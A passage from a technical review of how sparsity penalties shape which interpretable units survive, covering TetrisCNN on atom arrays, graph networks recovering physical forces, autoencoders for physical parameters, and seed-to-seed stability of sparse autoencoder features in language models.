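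The flat accuracy is good evidence that the task allows many solutions. It also means that the task did little to favour the surviving branches over the others, so their stability must depend heavily on the penalties. These favoured small patterns throughout the stable range. Each additional site multiplies the penalty by 4.6 even when the largest λ is 0.1, and by 100 when the largest λ is 1,000. Because the sweep made the penalties stronger and the preference for small patterns steeper together, it cannot show which change produced the stable selection.

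The 2024 study comes closer to separating them. Cybiński and colleagues simulated a chain of 150 spins and trained TetrisCNN to predict the magnetic field strength from snapshots along Z. With equal penalties, the bottleneck was already sparse, but the networks relied mainly on a three-site pattern and less on a two-site pattern. This makes sense because, with equal penalties, a three-site branch is penalized no more than the smaller branches it can replace.

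The main pattern had two sites when the researchers raised the largest λ to 0.001, ten times the smallest, and one site when they raised it above 0.1. Five initializations agreed in both cases, and the predictions became only slightly worse. The same data therefore produced two different descriptors, depending on the researchers' choice of λ. The penalties rose in the order in which the researchers had listed the patterns, not according to a measure of size.

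The selection can also depend more on the data than on the penalties' ranking. The same study includes a gauge theory, a model in which groups of four spins interact and pairs do not. Here the 2 × 2 square usually dominated whatever the penalties were, although smaller patterns were penalized less. When Cybiński and colleagues checked the raw data, they found that one product of four spins was the only correlator of that size or smaller that varied continuously with temperature. No less-penalized pattern could replace the square, so the penalty had little effect on the selection. In the simulated chain, snapshots along the Y axis gave a similar result. The magnetization along Y carries no information about the transition, and the networks selected adjacent pairs. At very steep penalties, the selection became unstable and the predictions became much worse.

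A descriptor that survives despite a high penalty is thus better evidence about the data than one that survives with a low penalty. The single-site branch in the Ising experiment has the smallest penalty on the list, so its survival is only weak evidence. The survival of the two pair branches in the XY experiment is stronger evidence, because the single-site branch had a much smaller penalty.

The test provides less evidence about which pairs matter. The three patterns the penalty kept in the XY experiment are exactly the one-site and two-site patterns on the list. The penalty separated two-site patterns from three-site ones but did not have to choose between pairs, and the list contained no pairs further apart than diagonal neighbors.

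### The candidate list, the symmetry and the task

Cybiński and colleagues checked whether larger patterns would have helped by replacing the list with a single site, a 2 × 2 square, a 4 × 4 square and the whole array. The penalty again suppressed the branches larger than 2 × 2. This barely reduced accuracy on the Ising data but lowered it by about one percentage point on the XY data, so the 4 × 4 branch had captured something there that the smaller ones missed.

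The number of descriptors depends on the symmetry the researchers impose. When the branches no longer averaged over rotations, the Ising network still kept one branch, but the XY network kept five instead of three. Horizontal and vertical pairs now counted separately, as did the two diagonals. The best network without this averaging was about one percentage point more accurate, mainly near the transition.

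Solutions that differ this little in accuracy may still not be interchangeable for someone who wants to understand the transition. Most snapshots come from times when the label is easy to predict, so a model can be noticeably worse at the transition and lose only a little overall accuracy. The X² term is another example, since it removes a 3% disagreement at the transition.

Changing the task can also change which branches the network selects. In the Ising experiment, the network again relied mostly on the single-site branch to predict the laser detuning, but it suppressed that branch and used several pairs to predict the strength of the driving field. The snapshots and penalties were the same, so a branch that disappears may still measure something physically important that the task does not need.

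### What the repeated runs can show

Averaging over runs can make different solutions look like one. Suppose five of ten networks kept only branch A and the other five kept only branch B. The average activations would show both branches at half strength, as if every network used both.

This is not a problem for the Ising result at strong penalties. The average activation of every other branch is close to zero there, so none of the ten networks can have relied much on those branches. The XY averages are less clear, because three branches could be active on average even if each network used only two. The ten re-pairings rule this out when the largest λ is 1,000, since each of those networks kept all three. They do not cover the weaker penalties, where the networks are most likely to differ. A nearly constant average accuracy also does not show that the networks make mistakes on the same snapshots.

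The runs also shared their labels, candidate list and penalties, so their agreement cannot test those choices. The XY descriptor also changed between analyses. In *TetrisCNN for detecting phase transitions and order parameters*, an abstract from June 2026, three months before the full paper, Cybiński (2026) reports that a different descriptor significantly improved predictions over Z data alone. It was the product of the X and Z readings at the same site, averaged over the array. Cybiński describes the correlators selected in that analysis as "remarkably stable" across initializations.

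In the September paper, the single-site branch computes the X magnetization instead, again with stable results. A single-site branch receives both readings, so it can compute either quantity, and the penalty counts sites, so it does not distinguish between them. But their physical interpretations are quite different. The X and Z readings come from separate runs of the experiment, so their product cannot show a correlation between the two spin components of one atom.

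## Finding forces and physical parameters where the answer is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the law that generates the data, so they can compare the units that survive a sparsity penalty with the variables that produced the data. Cybiński and colleagues had no known correct descriptors to compare against for their atom arrays.

### Messages between particles

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made this comparison with graph networks, a type of neural network for sets of interacting objects. They simulated four or eight particles in two or three dimensions and trained the networks to predict each particle's acceleration. One part of the network takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called the message from one to the other. A second part computes each particle's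 acceleration from its own properties and the sum of the messages it receives.

Newton's mechanics has the same structure, because a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. The messages could therefore be forces, although the training data contain only accelerations.

Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions of the network. One had 100 message components and no limit on their use. Another had only two or three components, matching the number of dimensions. The other two started with about 100 components but added either an L1 penalty with λ = 0.01 or the KL penalty, which makes unused components mostly noise. From each wide network, they took the two or three most active components and fitted each one as a weighted sum of the components of the true force. The table gives R², the share of variance that this fit explains.

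| Force | Dimensions | L1 | Bottleneck | KL | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.032 |
| Spring | 3 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.214 | 0.036 |
| Orbital, 1/r | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 | 0.000 |
| Orbital, 1/r | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 | 0.000 |
| Orbital, 1/r² | 2 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.770 | 0.004 |
| Orbital, 1/r² | 3 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.214 | 0.002 |
| Charges | 2 | 0.004 | 0.947 | 0.185 | 0.016 |
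| Charges | 3 | 0.002 | 0.980 | 0.425 | 0.013 |

For springs and orbits, the L1 penalty did about as well as a bottleneck of the right size, but for charged particles it failed completely while the bottleneck still worked.

A researcher who did not know the force could not have used prediction error to tell which network to interpret. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four, 0.94 compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck. For the 1/r force in three dimensions, the network without a limit had an error of 0.051 and the bottleneck 0.050, even though the bottleneck's messages matched the force almost perfectly and those of the network without a limit were unrelated to it.

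### Why the components come out mixed

Cranmer and colleagues argue that the messages should be forces. Their argument ignores mass and assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. If a particle has one neighbour, the second part of the network must turn the message e₁ into the force f₁. If it has two, that part must turn e₁ + e₂ into f₁ + f₂. Converting the messages before or after adding them therefore gives the same result, so the second part is a linear function of the message. If the message also has as many components as the force, this function can be inverted, and every message is a linear transformation of the force.

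The argument does not say which linear transformation. For the two-dimensional spring, symbolic regression found this formula for the most active message component of the L1 network, apart from rounding and a tiny constant:

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations and r is the distance. The formula gives the spring force along a direction about 66° from the horizontal, so it mixes the x and y components. The simulated forces point in all directions equally often, so rotating the axes does not change the average L1 penalty. Cranmer and colleagues allow for this by comparing each message component with a weighted sum of the force components. Two message components that followed the same direction would both pass this test, so it does not check whether the components together cover every direction. A physicist can still read the law from a single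 mixed component, because the force depends on distance in the same way in every direction.

The condition about any number of particles matters too. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, tested it on an earlier version that had bottlenecks but no penalty. They trained networks on systems of four or six bodies with a 1/r² force in three dimensions, then added more bodies. Networks with more than three message components became much less accurate, while those with two or three lost less accuracy. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that the wide networks had "cheated". For example, a message could just list the sender's properties and leave the second part of the network to work out the forces. That approach can fail when another body is added. With a fixed number of bodies, such a network can predict well without its messages being forces.

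### The charged particles

Cranmer and colleagues do not explain the failure on charges. In their appendix, they say only that failures are more likely when training does not find a compact message space of the right size, and they decline to generalise about when the method works.

One possible explanation follows from the paper's own argument. The second part of the network also receives the receiver's properties, so the linear function may differ between receivers. The force between two charges is proportional to q₁q₂/r², where q₁ belongs to the receiver. A message could carry only the sender's electric field, q₂/r² along the line between the charges, and the second part could multiply the summed messages by q₁. In these simulations every charge is +1 or −1, so the field and the force have the same size and the L1 penalty cannot favor one over the other. But the field points in the same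 direction as the force for half of the receivers and in the opposite direction for the other half. A single linear fit would then give an R² near zero, even though the messages carry a real physical quantity.

Fitting the positive and negative receivers separately would test this explanation, but Cranmer and colleagues do not report doing so. It is incomplete anyway, because the bottleneck network had the same freedom and still learned something close to the force.

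### The rerun with pruning

SymTorch is a software package that fits formulas to parts of trained networks. In the *SymTorch* paper, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four particles. They also added a fifth version, which starts with a wide message and removes the components that vary least until two remain, 65% of the way through training.

For each network, they ran symbolic regression on two message components, choosing the two most important if there were more. The table shows how many of the two gave the correct form of the law. The count is generous because it includes formulas with small extra constants and formulas that contain only Δx or only Δy.

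| Force | No limit | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Orbital, 1/r | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Orbital, 1/r² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Charges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the two versions that ended with exactly two components recovered every law. The L1 network again made the most accurate predictions for the charged particles, and also for the 1/r² force, but in both cases it recovered the law in only one component.

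In the first column, the unlimited network appears to succeed on springs, but both of its components followed only the vertical part of the force. Since the network predicted accelerations in both directions well, it must have carried the horizontal part in components that the researchers did not examine. A researcher who checks only the top two components can therefore find a correct formula and still miss one of the force's two directions.

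Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to match the bottleneck to the system without knowing the number of dimensions in advance, but they also describe removing components until the number matches the system's. The experiment shows that a network can start wide and still end with the right messages, but it does not show that pruning would stop at the right number by itself. The 2020 comparison has a milder version of this problem, because the researchers used the known number of dimensions to decide how many components to fit.

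### Force or acceleration

The true orbital force is proportional to m₁m₂, but the formulas for the messages contain only the sender's mass, m₂, and not the receiver's, m₁. Tan and colleagues explain that the network can either send forces and divide their total by m₁, or send each neighbour's contribution to the acceleration, in which m₁ has already cancelled, and pass on the total. Both give the same predictions for every input, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish between them.

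The mass was already missing in 2019, when Cranmer and colleagues recovered (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r² for the 1/r law. They described the expression with m₂ alone as the true force, though strictly it is the force per unit of receiver mass.

A physicist could settle the matter with Newton's third law, which the training does not use. Under this law, two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but if one has mass 1 and the other mass 10, their accelerations differ by a factor of ten. Requiring the message from A to B to be the exact opposite of the message from B to A would therefore rule out accelerations and, for charges, the electric field.

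### What the network had to be told

Cranmer and colleagues built much of the answer into the graph network by assuming that particles interact in pairs and that the effects add up. When they gave the properties of every particle to a symbolic regression program without the network, it found only meaningless equations. The network splits the problem into two functions that the program can fit one at a time. If each function required a search through a billion formulas, fitting them separately would mean searching two billion formulas, while fitting them together would mean searching 10¹⁸ combinations. The researchers also gave the program Δx, Δy and r instead of raw positions.

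Some of the variation in results comes from the search for a formula. For springs in three dimensions with the KL penalty, the 2020 appendix gives a failed formula from one regression program, but a table made with another program lists the same case as a success.

Cranmer and colleagues then applied the L1 version to a problem without a known law, predicting how dense the dark matter is around each clump, or halo, in a simulated universe. The penalty left one of the 100 components active, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The others all had standard deviations below 0.00000001. The formula they extracted, a sum over the masses of neighbouring halos weighted by distance, had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. They also repeated the training without the densest fifth of the halos. The extracted formula had the same form, and its error on the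 excluded halos was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network.

This is good evidence that the formula captures a regularity in the simulation. But without the masses as inputs, the same procedure produced a very similar formula, with the relative speeds of the halos in place of their masses and an error of 0.120. Heavy halos accelerate their neighbours, so speed can stand in for mass. If the inputs had never included mass, the surviving component would have depended on speed and looked just as sparse.

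### Parameters of waves and flows

Lu, Kim and Soljačić (2020), in *Extracting Interpretable Physical Parameters from Spatiotemporal Systems using Unsupervised Learning*, looked for constants in equations of motion. They used simulations of waves and flows in which constants such as viscosity varied from one simulation to the next. An encoder took part of a simulation as input and produced five latent parameters under a KL penalty. A decoder used these parameters and the starting state of another part of the simulation to predict what happened next. Because the decoder already had the starting state, the latent parameters only had to encode how the system changes over time.

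In two of the datasets, one constant varied and one latent parameter remained. In the third, a dye spread through a moving fluid. Three quantities varied there, the diffusion constant and the two components of the drift velocity, and three latent parameters remained. Linear fits to the true values gave an R² of at least 0.96 in every case, and adding 10% noise to the data hardly changed this.

The learned velocity components were rotated relative to the true ones, as the forces had been. One latent parameter had an R² of 0.205 with the horizontal velocity and 0.818 with the vertical velocity, which corresponds to a rotation of about 27°. Two latent parameters together fit both velocities almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues had drawn both velocity components from the same normal distribution, so the data had no preferred axes.

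The diffusion constant did get its own latent parameter. Lu and colleagues attribute such separation to the penalty, which favours independent latent parameters, and to the design of the network. Independence alone cannot explain it, because their diffusion constant was also almost normally distributed, and after rescaling, any rotation of three independent normal variables gives three new variables that are also independent and normal. The separation probably comes from the noise, which the encoder sets separately for each latent parameter. Predictions may require different precision for the diffusion constant and the velocity. If so, mixing them would force the encoder to store the less important one more precisely than necessary, which raises the penalty. Mixing the two velocity components does not raise it, because they matter equally.

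In the last and more realistic test, Lu and colleagues simulated light pulses in 200 optical fibres, varying four properties of the core (two radii and two electrical constants). Three latent parameters remained, none of which was one of these properties. Two directions in the latent space instead matched the pulse's group velocity (R² = 0.966) and its second-order dispersion (R² = 0.863), which measures how the pulse spreads. Higher-order dispersion also affected the pulses, but it varied together with these two quantities, so it did not need its own parameter.

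The third latent parameter matched nothing in the equation for the pulse. When Lu and colleagues varied it and held the others fixed, the phase of the predicted pulse moved at a different speed. They traced this to imperfect preprocessing, so the parameter had captured real variation in the dataset that did not come from the physics of the fibre. A count of surviving units can therefore include artefacts, and it can also leave out real quantities that vary together.

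These successes also relied on the researchers' choices. They built in the assumption that the same local rule applies everywhere in space, and they tuned the penalty strength for each problem, from 0.0001 to 0.02. They chose the value that kept the most latent parameters while leaving them independent and clearly separate from the unused ones. Tuning this way does not require the true values, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice can be ambiguous. A very strong penalty removes every parameter, and a very weak one fails to make them independent.

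### Two latents for three parameters

*Machine learning of Kondo physics using variational autoencoders and symbolic regression* (Miles, Carbone and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly how the count depends on the penalty. Its subject is a standard model of a single impurity in a metal. The impurity's spectral function describes how it responds when an electron enters or leaves at each energy. This curve has a central peak whose width depends on the Kondo temperature, an energy scale that emerges from the impurity's interaction with the metal's electrons.

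Miles and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with ten latents to reproduce about 28,000 such curves. Three parameters generated the curves: the repulsion U between two electrons on the impurity, its coupling Γ to the metal, and its energy level ε. As the penalty grew, the number of active latents fell from 4 to 3 to 2. On a second dataset with five generating parameters, it fell from 6 to 5 to 4. At some penalty strengths the count differed by one between runs, and they plotted the run with the fewest active latents out of three.

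The correct count lay in the range where a stronger penalty began to damage the reconstruction badly. A test without any penalty gave roughly the same numbers; the reconstruction worsened quickly once the network had fewer than about three latents for the first dataset, or five for the second. A researcher could thus have estimated how many parameters generated the data, at least to within one.

The latents did not, however, correspond one to one with U, Γ and ε. There was no reason they should, since any three numbers from which U, Γ and ε can be calculated describe the curves equally well. Miles and colleagues then used a stronger penalty that left only two latents for the first dataset, so that the network would have to combine the parameters. One latent had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the Kondo temperature. The other tracked the asymmetry between adding and removing an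 electron.

Physicists already considered both quantities important, so the penalty produced a meaningful description. It also discarded real information, since the two-latent network missed fine details of the smaller side peaks that networks with weaker penalties captured on the larger dataset. Whether to describe the data with three parameters or with only the Kondo temperature and the asymmetry depends on how much detail the researcher is willing to lose.

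Miles and colleagues disclose the prior knowledge they used. They rescaled the curves according to a known physical rule and sampled the energies near zero on a logarithmic grid, which made the tiny Kondo scale visible and its logarithm a natural variable. They did several runs at the chosen penalty and kept the one with the fewest active latents and the simplest structure. They gave the symbolic regression only unitless ratios, such as U/Γ. For the first latent, it found ε(ε + U)/(UΓ), which is the main part of the known formula for the logarithm of the Kondo temperature.

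For the second latent it found ε/(U + Γ), which fitted the latent better than the formula they had expected, (U + 2ε)/Γ. They noticed that the latent ordered very asymmetric curves poorly, and when they excluded those curves, they recovered the expected formula.

There is a physical reason, independent of the fit, to prefer the expected formula. Without a magnetic field, the model is exactly symmetric when ε = −U/2, so a measure of asymmetry should be zero. The expected formula is always zero in this case. The other formula gives about −0.45 when Γ is a tenth of U and −0.25 when Γ equals U, so it assigns different values to curves that are all symmetric.

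## Whether the same features return under a new random seed

Miles and colleagues could prefer one formula to another because they knew when their impurity model is symmetric. Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers often do an easier check, which is to train a second SAE on the same activations with a new seed and see whether the same latents return. The published share of latents that return ranges from 30% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how studies compare latents.

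### Pairing the latents of two SAEs

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so the comparison starts with the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other. Best-match pairing matches each atom in the first dictionary with the most similar atom in the second, even if several atoms share a partner. One-to-one pairing gives every atom its own partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm can find this pairing.

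Suppose two dictionaries have two atoms each, with these similarities:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best-match pairing matches both A₁ and A₂ to B₁, for an average similarity of 0.85. One-to-one pairing maximizes total similarity, so it selects 0.3 + 0.8 over 0.9 + 0.1. The average drops to 0.55, and A₁ is no longer paired with its near-copy, B₁. If a similarity of 0.7 counts as a return, both atoms return under best-match pairing, but only A₂ returns under one-to-one pairing.

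Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the share of matched latents hardly depended on the matching method. Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98% overlap between the two methods' matches.

The threshold for counting two atoms as a match matters far more. Most studies use 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46° between them. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, both on the language model Qwen3-8B. They found that 73% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

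Those figures also depend on a stricter rule, which Ghosh and colleagues took from Paulo and Belrose. Besides its atom, each latent has an encoder direction, the weights that determine which inputs activate it. The rule pairs the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by atom and once by encoder direction. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed the threshold.

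Some studies report the average similarity instead of the share of atoms that pass a threshold, but the same average can correspond to different shares. The average is 0.8 if half of the atoms return exactly and the other half find partners at 0.6, or if every atom finds a partner at 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, 50% of atoms pass in the first case and 100% in the second. The result also depends on which latents are counted. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) treats a latent as alive only if its encoder direction and atom have a similarity above 0.1, which excludes latents that collapsed during training.

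Two latents with closely matching atoms may still behave differently. Li (2026) tested this on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using L1-trained SAEs from five seeds. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed that of its match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of latents. No pair passed when the second SAE had random atoms or when Li shuffled the matches.

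Li also gives a formula for the same error measured at the layer where the removal happens:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity between the atoms, ρ is the similarity between the two latents' activations across inputs, and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. When c is 0.7, the formula gives at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, even if the activations are perfectly proportional. So in a pair that only just meets the usual threshold of 0.7, the second latent misses at least half of the first's contribution, measured by squared size.

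### What chance would produce

Two dictionaries of random directions would also show some similarity by chance. In 768 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size, but the best match among 16,384 candidates reaches about 0.14. An average similarity therefore needs to be corrected for chance. At this size, the share of features that match at 0.7 or above needs no correction, because almost no random pair would be that similar.

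The best-match similarity expected by chance rises as the number of dimensions falls. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives this chance level from the distribution of the largest of many random similarities, and the formula matched simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%. In a small 128-dimensional network, Liu measured an average best-match similarity of 0.73 between runs, 2.44 times the chance level. This implies a chance level of 0.30, so perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance.

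A synthetic test by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, shows why the baseline matters. They trained SAEs with 80 latents on data built from 800 true features in 20 dimensions. The atoms had an average similarity of 0.74 to their assigned true features, not far above the similarity of about 0.67 between a random direction and its nearest true feature. The random baseline is this high because 800 features crowd a 20-dimensional space and the test counts opposite directions as matches. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports the similarity score for two random dictionaries of the same size next to its own.

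Random directions are still a weak baseline for trained dictionaries. Two SAEs trained on the same activations might both place their atoms along the directions where the data vary most, and so beat this baseline without finding any features. Gerasimov and colleagues used a harder control by training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that returned in nearly every run fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. The agreement between SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 therefore depends on something the model learned in training.

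### Thirty percent on Llama

Early results were reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust across two seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds. Those SAEs were fairly small and used ReLU latents with an L1 penalty.

Paulo and Belrose trained larger TopK SAEs and gave every run the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, shared 30%.

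They then compared nine runs on Pythia and found that about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of returning in each other run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore return often and others rarely.

Latents that activated often tended to return in every run, and the rarest tended to return in none, although a fair number of frequently active latents also failed to return. Many of the missing latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given this description could predict its activations with 87% accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might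 never have found the citation latent.

On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 loss shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE loss. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another among the k largest. They conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

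### Why Song and colleagues found more agreement

Song and colleagues say the low figures are avoidable. Their score pairs atoms one-to-one across seeds and averages the similarity of the pairs. It uses no threshold and doesn't test the encoder. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M with 16,384 latents and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536.

The 0.82 on Pythia is an average similarity, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42% on the same model, which is the share of features that matched. In Song and colleagues' comparison of two of their TopK dictionaries, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Given an average of about 0.82, between 54% and 83% of the pairs must have exceeded 0.7. The strict rule would lower this share because it also requires the encoder directions to match.

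The metric explains only part of the gap. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, latents whose two pairings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72 and the rest averaged 0.33, so the overall average was below 0.72. Their dictionary was twice as large as Song and colleagues', and they found that larger dictionaries overlap less. They also studied a feedforward layer, whereas Song and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Training length cannot explain the gap, because longer training increases overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with Song and colleagues' 500 million.

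For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues also tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest agreement between runs. For TopK on Pythia this was k = 20, the lowest value they tried. Their result shows that most atoms return at some settings, but not that most would return in a typical published SAE.

The two studies also rank the L1 penalty differently. On Pythia, Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored only 0.47. Their most consistent setting was the strongest penalty in the sweep, where many latents were dead or almost never active. Dead latents get no reconstruction gradient, so they match poorly between runs, but they count equally in the average. The regularly active latents may agree much better. Each type of SAE was also compared at its own best sparsity, so the low score does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's comparison at similar sparsity.

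Even among TopK latents, agreement depends on how often a latent is active. The average similarity rose from 0.51 in the group active least often to 0.96 in the group active most often, although these groups contained only 127 and 33 latents, respectively. The middle group, with about 10,000 latents, averaged 0.84.

Another of their synthetic tests shows that disagreement between runs does not always mean failure to recover the true features. They gave an SAE 160 latents for data with 80 true features. The atoms matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that the spare latents become near-duplicates, so several atoms are good candidates for the same feature. The comparison with the true features also includes only the 80 best-matched latents, while the comparison between runs includes all 160.

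### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

Two runs are too few to show how often a latent would return, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. As in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, only the initial weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7.

The average latent returned in about 75% of the other runs. This is also the expected share of latents that match between any two runs, so it is directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, except that the 75% figure ignores the encoder. The latents were split, as the nine Pythia runs suggested. About 52% returned in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. They call another 10%, which returned in at most 5% of the runs, unstable. The remaining 38% fell between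 these limits, with relatively few near the middle.

Unstable latents tend to detect fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often detect phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted a balanced set of 100 latents into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

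Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting randomly chosen latents from each group to zero. They measured how much this worsened the SAE's reconstruction, and how much it worsened GPT-2's predictions when that reconstruction replaced the original activations. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers zeroed four times as many unstable latents to make the comparison fair. Zeroing the unstable latents still did much less damage.

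This holds for the groups as a whole but not for every latent. The tilted atoms that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 were important but rarely returned under a new seed, and they are so few that a random sample would include almost none of them.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE at similar sparsity on the same layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct its input at several values of k.

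| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 penalty again gives the most stable latents at similar sparsity, which supports Paulo and Belrose. But the L1 SAEs leave 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Some of the extra stability could come from leaving out parts of the activations for which different runs would learn different latents.

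### The same region with different axes

When an atom from one run does not appear in the others, those runs may have missed that part of the activation space, or they may have covered it with different atoms. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can serve as its axes, so two SAEs could represent the same plane without sharing any atoms.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that other runs often cover the same region. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable atoms as the second run's own main directions did. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable atoms by direction alone, and it worked about as well on a different run as on the run it was trained on.

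The unstable atoms still span a large region, about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by their measure of effective dimension, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable atoms. Knowing that a feature lies in a 450-dimensional space is much less informative than knowing the plane it lies in.

One experiment tested whether a shared region could cause this kind of instability, using synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. The atoms for the first eighty returned in nearly every run and matched the true features. The atoms for the twenty in the plane returned only about 25% of the time and matched poorly, although the subspaces they spanned were more alike between runs than chance would predict.

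Different choices of axes within the plane cannot fully explain why atoms failed to return in this experiment. If each run had placed twenty atoms at random angles exactly in the plane, almost every atom would have had a neighbour within 46° in any other run and would have counted as returning. The runs therefore probably recovered the plane only approximately, with some atoms lying partly outside it.

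The data also contained more information than the SAEs extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's atom. The corrected vectors clustered around the true features, and using the cluster centres as atoms brought the dictionary considerably closer to those features. The method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, so it would not work directly on a language model. But it shows that, although the SAE's axes were arbitrary in this example, the twenty features were real and a different analysis could partly find them.

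These results support a position between recovering real features and choosing one simple solution among many. A researcher could have good grounds for saying that GPT-2 represents word fragments in a certain region of its activation space, but none for saying that "Tor" has its own direction there. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

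### Building a dictionary from latents that return

Combining several runs can also produce a single, more stable SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of independently trained SAEs, dropped any atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining atom returned. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that returned most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

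The pooled SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Starting from the atoms that returned least often gave a worse SAE than starting from random weights and training for the same time. On standard tests, descriptions of the pooled SAE's latents predicted activations slightly better than those of an ordinary SAE's latents (0.850 versus 0.818). The pooled SAE did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier detects (0.258 versus 0.269 on one, 0.090 versus 0.107 on the other).

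The dictionary is stable partly because the researchers chose atoms that tend to return under new seeds. Further training also made some of the atoms less likely to match those of other runs. Evidently, some directions that other seeds do not find help reduce the reconstruction error, so removing every unstable latent would make reconstruction worse.

### Disagreement that longer training removes

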